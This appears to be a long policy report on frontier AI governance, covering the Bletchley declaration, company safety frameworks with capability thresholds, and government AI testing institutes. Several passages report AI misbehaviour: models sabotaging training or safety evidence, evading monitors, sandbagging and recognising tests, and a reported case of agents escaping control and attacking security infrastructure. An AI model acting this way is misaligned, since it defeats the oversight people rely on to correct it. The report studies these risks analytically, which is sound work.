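Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests a company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Because this covered only tests that had been done, a company that ran none had no results to report. Companies could also still release a model after reporting alarming results.

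Campaigners wanted much stricter rules than those in Biden's executive order. Miotti proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, except at a single international laboratory. Biden's threshold was a hundred times higher, and developers who crossed it only had to report to the government.

The order also addresses present harms. Its eight guiding principles include workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register deal with matters other than frontier models. On the same day, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that also mentions CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

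The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The Department of Commerce used it to demand information from developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He could do so alone because Congress had never voted on it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

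### The Bletchley Declaration

The AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. In a speech the week before, Sunak had warned that AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons and that, in an unlikely but extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined a year later.

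The governments began with present harms, affirming "the necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, bias, privacy, accountability and deceptive content. They then turned to frontier AI. Their central statement on severe risks was that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", where control concerns whether AI does what humans intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making risks such as disinformation worse. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

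The declaration's phrase "issues of control" is milder than the "loss of control" in Britain's own introduction to the summit, and broad enough to include even minor deviations. The declaration does not mention extinction or weapons. This loose wording made it easier for 28 countries to agree, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of what each government believed about loss of control in the strict sense.

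The actions the signatories agreed to are looser still. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and the word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the declaration. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, support an international research network, and meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline, budget or penalty. On the five-step scale of coverage, it takes both risks to the first step in 28 countries at once, but only points towards the second.

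China's signature attracted attention because the United States had been restricting its access to advanced chips for a year. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) mentioned both countries' agreement in its opening sentence. But China was not part of the smaller group that discussed testing on the second day. The group's conclusions, published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), list ten of the 28 countries, the EU and firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The participating governments planned to work on tests with others that had "aligned interests".

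According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies went from briefing officials about their models' risks to committing to independent testing at that second meeting, at Bletchley. The meeting's statement is more cautious. In it, companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on tests, and governments acknowledged their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. No company promised to submit a particular model or to withhold one that failed. The most tangible result was the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched to do the testing.

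Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that the event was closed and dominated by large technology companies, and that the people most affected by AI, such as workers managed by algorithm, had little say. Harris made a related point in London on the opening day, when she asked whether losing health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an elderly man.

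The declaration partly supports the critics. It names present harms and calls them critically important, but its agenda for joint action is explicitly about "frontier AI risk", and the signatories did not commit to any new joint action on biased hiring software or surveillance. But many had other laws or negotiations covering these issues, including the EU's AI Act, which was then in its final weeks of bargaining.

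### How far attention rose

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The number of AI-related bills in the US Congress roughly doubled over the same period, from 88 to 181. These counts cover AI in general, so they cannot show how much of the increase concerned loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

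A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda*, did separate kinds of risk. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 until 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which they judged 74 to be really about it. Three readers then classified each article by whether its core argument concerned a concrete short-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians only 14.

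Bruinsma and colleagues found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. If attention to extinction had crowded out attention to present harms, long-term risks should have gained ground after ChatGPT. Their sample is small and comes from one country, where the debate may have differed from the one in London or Washington.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which they still ranked higher. This is good evidence about the public, but ministers have limited staff and time, so they may still face a trade-off between the two kinds of risk.

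Polls from 2023 suggest that the public also wanted action on the extreme risks. In YouGov surveys of British and American adults cited by Miotti, 83% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 78% supported a "global watchdog". Campaign groups commissioned those polls, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that a catastrophe is possible.

Some critics have since moved closer to Tegmark's position that both kinds of risk deserve attention. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign group, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks are serious, but still objects when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already in use need governing.

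## How company safety frameworks turn a risk into a threshold

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a test shows danger. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, six weeks before governments at the Bletchley summit encouraged AI companies to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities.

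These documents rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, then the company must protect the model better against misuse and theft. In 2023 a company could make such a promise without predicting when models would become dangerous, or whether they ever would.

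### How the idea spread

The proposal came from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that declares a model unsafe to train without a certain protection has a strong reason to build that protection in time. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its policy and that governments would later draw on it when writing laws.

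Rivals did copy it. OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), each company agreed to publish a protocol explaining how it will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

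By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had promised one at Seoul but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

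### Help with biological weapons, step by step

A framework begins with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model's capabilities could lead to mass harm. In one of Meta's threat models, an AI model enables a small group with low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory protocols reliably. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Stelling and colleagues consider this breakdown the best description of its kind in any framework.

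A company's threat model determines what it measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, prioritises biology because the potential harm is greater. It gives less attention to nuclear weapons because building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and because nobody can fully study the problem without classified information.

Next the company sets the threshold. The three best-known frameworks define it in similar ways.

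| Company | Who receives the help | Baseline for comparison | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
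| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

All three thresholds concern a person working with a model, because the same answer can be useless to a beginner and tell a virologist nothing new. The baseline also matters, because if OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, each increase in help could look small while the total kept growing.

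Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a second, higher threshold for novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making such weapons.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's uses the word "significantly" and OpenAI's uses "meaningful", and neither company quantifies its term. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on measurable thresholds, and eight received 10% or less.

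Evaluation usually starts with quick automated tests, such as questions about laboratory work. If a model does badly on them, the company can usually conclude that the model is below the threshold. If it does well, the company needs slower and more expensive evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices, and tested whether the model could automate part of acquiring a pathogen. Testers must also draw out the model's best performance, since a determined attacker would do the same. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it gets a warning before a model can reach a critical level between two rounds of testing.

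By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

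The company's response to such doubt has been to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards that its policy requires for this level:

- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous content.
- Vetted users can get exemptions for legitimate work.
- Staff and paid outsiders search for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.
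- Security controls protect the model's weights, because a thief who had them could remove the other safeguards.

Security has its own scale, from 1 to 5, developed by the research organisation RAND. For models that could help with CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

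The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. It does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

The best-documented case so far of a company holding back a model concerned the risk of cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and delayed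 parts of the model's development and release.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. It also judged the new safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model two days later and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

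The threshold made a difference here, since a test result led to a response that set OpenAI back several weeks in a fiercely competitive market. But OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards to add, and when they were good enough. A separate two-week pause in some of its training followed the Hugging Face incident and was unrelated to any threshold.

### The same steps for loss of control

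Loss of control is harder to fit into this scheme, partly because there is no attacker whose skills and budget a company can estimate. In Anthropic's main scenario, staff at an AI company rely heavily on AI systems and give them access to sensitive assets. The systems sabotage the work, for instance by manipulating how the company trains their successors or the evidence it uses to judge their safety.

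The Canadian company Cohere leaves autonomy and self-replication out of its framework because, it says, the research lacks mature methods and often a clear threat model. That complaint was reasonable at the time. The Hugging Face incident has since provided a real case, though one far less serious than the scenarios these frameworks are meant to prevent.

Companies have also struggled to choose a threshold. Anthropic's first policy used the ability to replicate and survive autonomously, much like the ability ARC had tested in GPT-4. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had originally set, did not require stricter safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that leads to more testing instead. It also added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research, because progress could then outpace the company's capacity to assess new dangers.

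This second threshold was no easier to define, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the February 2026 version, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases in which progress stays steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

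OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds closer to loss of control itself. A model reaches the second of OpenAI's three tiers if it broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. OpenAI describes its tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

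For biological weapons, a company can set a threshold on ability alone, because it can assume that some user will have bad intentions. For loss of control, it also has to know the model's propensities, because a highly capable model that never acts against its operators would cross a threshold based on ability alone and still be fairly safe.

Propensities are difficult to test because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. It may also do worse than it could on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is encouraging,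 but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what the company's alignment tests can show.

Anthropic has a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

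Companies have no agreed safeguard for a model that crosses a threshold for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues scored them on "assurance processes", which are measures that give positive evidence that a model will not escape control. Most companies described research they hoped to do, and the median score was 6%, the lowest for any type of safeguard. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Such an argument, which engineers call a safety case, could draw on code review, restricted access, monitoring, and evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies. A safety case may well be sound, but it is harder to check than a classifier, which testers can attack repeatedly while counting how often they get through.

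Withholding a model keeps it away from would-be terrorists, but the model can still escape control before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Frameworks have therefore begun to cover use inside the company as well. Google DeepMind now requires internal approval for high-risk internal uses of models that reach its thresholds for AI research or for stealth, but not for developing those models further.

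### Which risks the companies name

METR's comparison from December 2025 lists the risks in each of the twelve published policies. The counts are:

| Risk | Policies that name it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or other CBRN weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 |

Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. The three companies in the last row are Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. A broader label could add Microsoft and the coding start-up Magic, which list similar forms of autonomy. Four companies name neither automated AI research nor loss of control: Meta, Cohere, the chipmaker NVIDIA and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere is also the only one that does not mention biological weapons. It does list malware, and counting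 that as a cyberattack risk would bring the cyberattack total to eleven.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each added an explicit entry for misalignment or loss of control since METR's comparison. But nearly every company started with misuse, where it could borrow threat models and experts from biosecurity and cybersecurity. For loss of control, companies had to develop much of this themselves.

### What the 2026 versions changed

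Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic published nine versions in less than three years, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four in less than two years.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was the most drastic. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter measures if other companies don't.

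Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

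One reason the company gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had described its own highest level of security as "currently not possible".

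Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Outside experts must review any report that covers a model above the threshold for AI research and omits important information from its public version. Misaligned AI has its own row in the main table of thresholds. But the table has no row for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which METR had listed among the risks in the 2025 policy.

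*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow in practice. Its main concern is that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Google DeepMind mostly made its framework stricter. The April 2026 version adds "tracked capability levels", which lead to assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. One covers CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and another is the threshold for stealth. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, points out that the new version also raises the recommended security for models open to dangerous misuse.

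OpenAI had made its larger changes a year earlier, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and kept three risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the new structure clearly better but the document "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, which includes tiers for loss of control, to meet new laws in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach.

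All three companies have at some point allowed themselves to take competitors into account. Google DeepMind, for example, may treat the added risk of a release as low if a rival's equally capable model is already public with few safeguards. This is logical for a single decision, since holding back a model does little good when people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

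### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from not adopting measures that at least one competitor has already written down. The gap is widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best provisions together would score 75%. Appointing a risk officer or letting internal auditors check the company's work does not require solving a scientific problem.

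Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks. The companies test for dangers already listed in their frameworks, and no framework describes a process for discovering new kinds. No company states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, including OpenAI, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

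METR's comparison looks more favourable because it records only whether a policy includes an element. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. Stelling and colleagues scored how firmly each company commits to stopping development if its safeguards fall short, and gave none more than 50%. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risk is "material and unjustifiable".

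The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge:

- They assess documents, so a company with good but unpublished practices scores badly, and one that breaks its promises can score well.
- They record whether a company describes a process, and a company can earn credit for a threshold that it has set too high to be useful.
- Scoring involves judgement. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.
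- SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.
- The scores for Anthropic are for its 2025 policy and do not reflect the 2026 rewrite.

The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and no AI company has had that long.

There is a good case for some of the flexible wording that lowers companies' scores. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company missed one deadline by three days because its staff wanted to improve the tests. It found that the schedule favoured frequent testing over thorough testing, and later extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule that 1% of computing power be used to draw out a model's abilities, because research can quickly make such details obsolete. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic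 while the science is uncertain, and that independent auditors could hold a company to account even without firm public promises.

That argument works better for methods than for consequences. A company can replace an outdated biology test with a harder one without weakening its policy. But if it can also decide afterwards whether a bad result requires action, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceed those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, omitted them.

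## How governments built testing institutes, and how those changed

xAI could drop its capability thresholds after its own model had exceeded them because nobody outside the company had a say in the matter. Governments began to test models themselves through safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

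These three institutes share a basic design, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS. They are technical bodies inside government that work on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and they have no power to regulate.

### From access agreement to report

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, so its work starts with an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on such tests, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

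The institutes' tests resemble those that companies run under their own frameworks, and include practical tasks such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. The British and US institutes ran their first joint test in autumn 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, and in most cases the testers got around the safeguards.

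The institute then gives its findings to the developer, which can make changes before release. The institute may also publish a report. The report on Claude came out in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The institutes said the report was not a judgement on whether the model was safe to release, a decision that stayed with Anthropic.

Tests like these can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They want developers to give outside testers access to the model's internal workings as well. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99%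 of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Rost (2026) is more pessimistic in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem once the model can detect a test and adjust its behaviour. The experiment gives some reason to try anyway, but researchers had set up the deception in it and could label the examples, which nobody can do in the same way for a goal they don't know about.

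### Why the first institutes had no powers

A minister or president can set up an office quickly, but it generally takes legislation to give that office the power to demand access to models or stop a release. Rishi Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The US institute was part of NIST, which writes voluntary standards and is not a regulator. There was also little to enforce in 2023, because nobody had agreed on a test that a model must pass.

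Voluntary arrangements also had advantages, because the institutes needed the companies' technical help and often their former employees. But IAPS notes that this closeness, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

In 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the British institute could not get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, although the published statement from that meeting was vaguer. The committee called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, as Wired-Gov reported in May 2024; there was almost no penalty available other than bad publicity.

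CSIS compares the institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests new cars and gives them safety ratings of up to five stars. Most carmakers cooperate willingly because a good rating helps sales. CSIS hopes a good test result could similarly help an AI company win customers.

The analogy leaves out much of what makes the car agency effective. The agency can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, set binding standards and order recalls. A safety institute that wants to test an unreleased model must ask the developer for access.

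### Four bodies compared

The British institute has far more money than the American one, though most leading developers are American. The US body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | UK institute | US institute | Japanese institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of a larger agency's budget | Part of the European Commission's budget |
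| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | "Tiny", according to ABC News | A few dozen | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them working on safety |
| Mandate | Test frontier models and research their risks | Test models and develop voluntary standards | Write testing guidance and coordinate ministries | Implement the AI Act |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

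The AI Office is a regulator that also tests models. Its powers over general-purpose models come from the AI Act, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The budgets are hard to compare directly because the AI Office also promotes research and innovation. The British institute is the closest to a pure testing organisation.

### The international network

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network to connect these bodies. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several did not yet have a safety institute. China was not a member, and Chinese research organisations formed their own counterpart in early 2025.

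The members wanted to agree on how to test models and avoid repeating each other's work. CSIS points out that governments had not settled what counts as a frontier model or a secure system. If ten governments each defined a safe model differently, developers would have to satisfy ten sets of tests. The founding statement listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing tests together, but it set no specific goals.

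The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. It has since run joint testing exercises. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The summits after Bletchley

The emphasis of the summits shifted in the same direction. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

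At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The summit's declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Vance's main complaint, by contrast, was about too much regulation.

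India organised the Delhi summit around seven themes, including "safe and trusted AI", jobs, science and access to computing power. This breadth is unsurprising, since many more countries attended, and most of them have no frontier AI company and want to know how they can benefit from the technology. Severe risks were no longer the main reason for meeting, but they remained part of the process, and Bengio and colleagues published an edition of their scientific report before each of the two summits.

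Seth and Sankarapu see the summits and the institutes' new names as part of a single trend away from testing for catastrophic risks before release, though they add that each change had its own cause. Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit ended.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would focus on. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

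When the government introduced the institute in November 2023, it named four subjects for testing: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts (including biased outputs and discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. So Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was only partly right when he later said that its focus had been on security from the start.

The press release does not mention loss of control. Ten days later, however, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with those risks (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

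Loss of control remained part of the British institute's remit after the name change, as its later work shows. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. In July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The institute did stop working on bias. Kyle said that other parts of the department were dealing with it, including through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a parliamentary committee, found large gaps in that wider system. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates them. Its examples include software that profiles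 prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The institute had never been able to stop such uses, so its withdrawal did not cause the gaps, but it did take the government's best-funded AI testers away from the problem.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI in the United States

The US institute's first year under President Trump was more turbulent. Kelly left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners left out AI safety and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

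In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The new centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and guard against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology.

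| Risk | UK remit after February 2025 | US remit after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Stayed | Stayed |
| Cyberattacks | Stayed | Stayed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added | Not named |
| Backdoors in foreign AI | Not named | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Left | Not named |
| Loss of control | Stayed, but missing from the press release | Not named |

The word "demonstrable" made it harder to include loss of control, because in June 2025 the evidence for that risk came from laboratory experiments and not from a real incident. An official who wanted to study it could still have argued that the list gave only examples. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre a small role by asking it to help with a research programme on interpretability and control. The plan treated control as a technical problem to fund and did not require developers'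 models to pass any test.

By October 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the name is not evidence that the centre's remit had grown to include loss of control. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far surpasses people, and such systems are central to many loss-of-control scenarios.

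### A narrower mandate, or the price of survival

Many critics saw the renamings as a retreat. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article for the Harvard Kennedy School, described the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the British institute's partnership with military scientists. It argued that frontier models have security flaws, so using them in defence could make a country less safe.

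The opposing view is that the institutes survived because they changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the US institute's core mission had continued under a new name and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Congress did not do so before Trump took office, and the new administration could just as easily have closed the institute instead of renaming it.

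Some people who worried about extreme risks accepted the word "security". ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, used it to mean treating superintelligence like nerve gas. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) proposed a "US AI Security Institute" with power to regulate frontier developers.

The term "safety" had also become awkward because people used it for so many things. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, notes that the British government had defined it as preventing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers both a biased hiring tool and a runaway system. Fortune (2025) observed that Kyle's argument for the new name sounded very similar to the American position in Paris, with its stress on growth.

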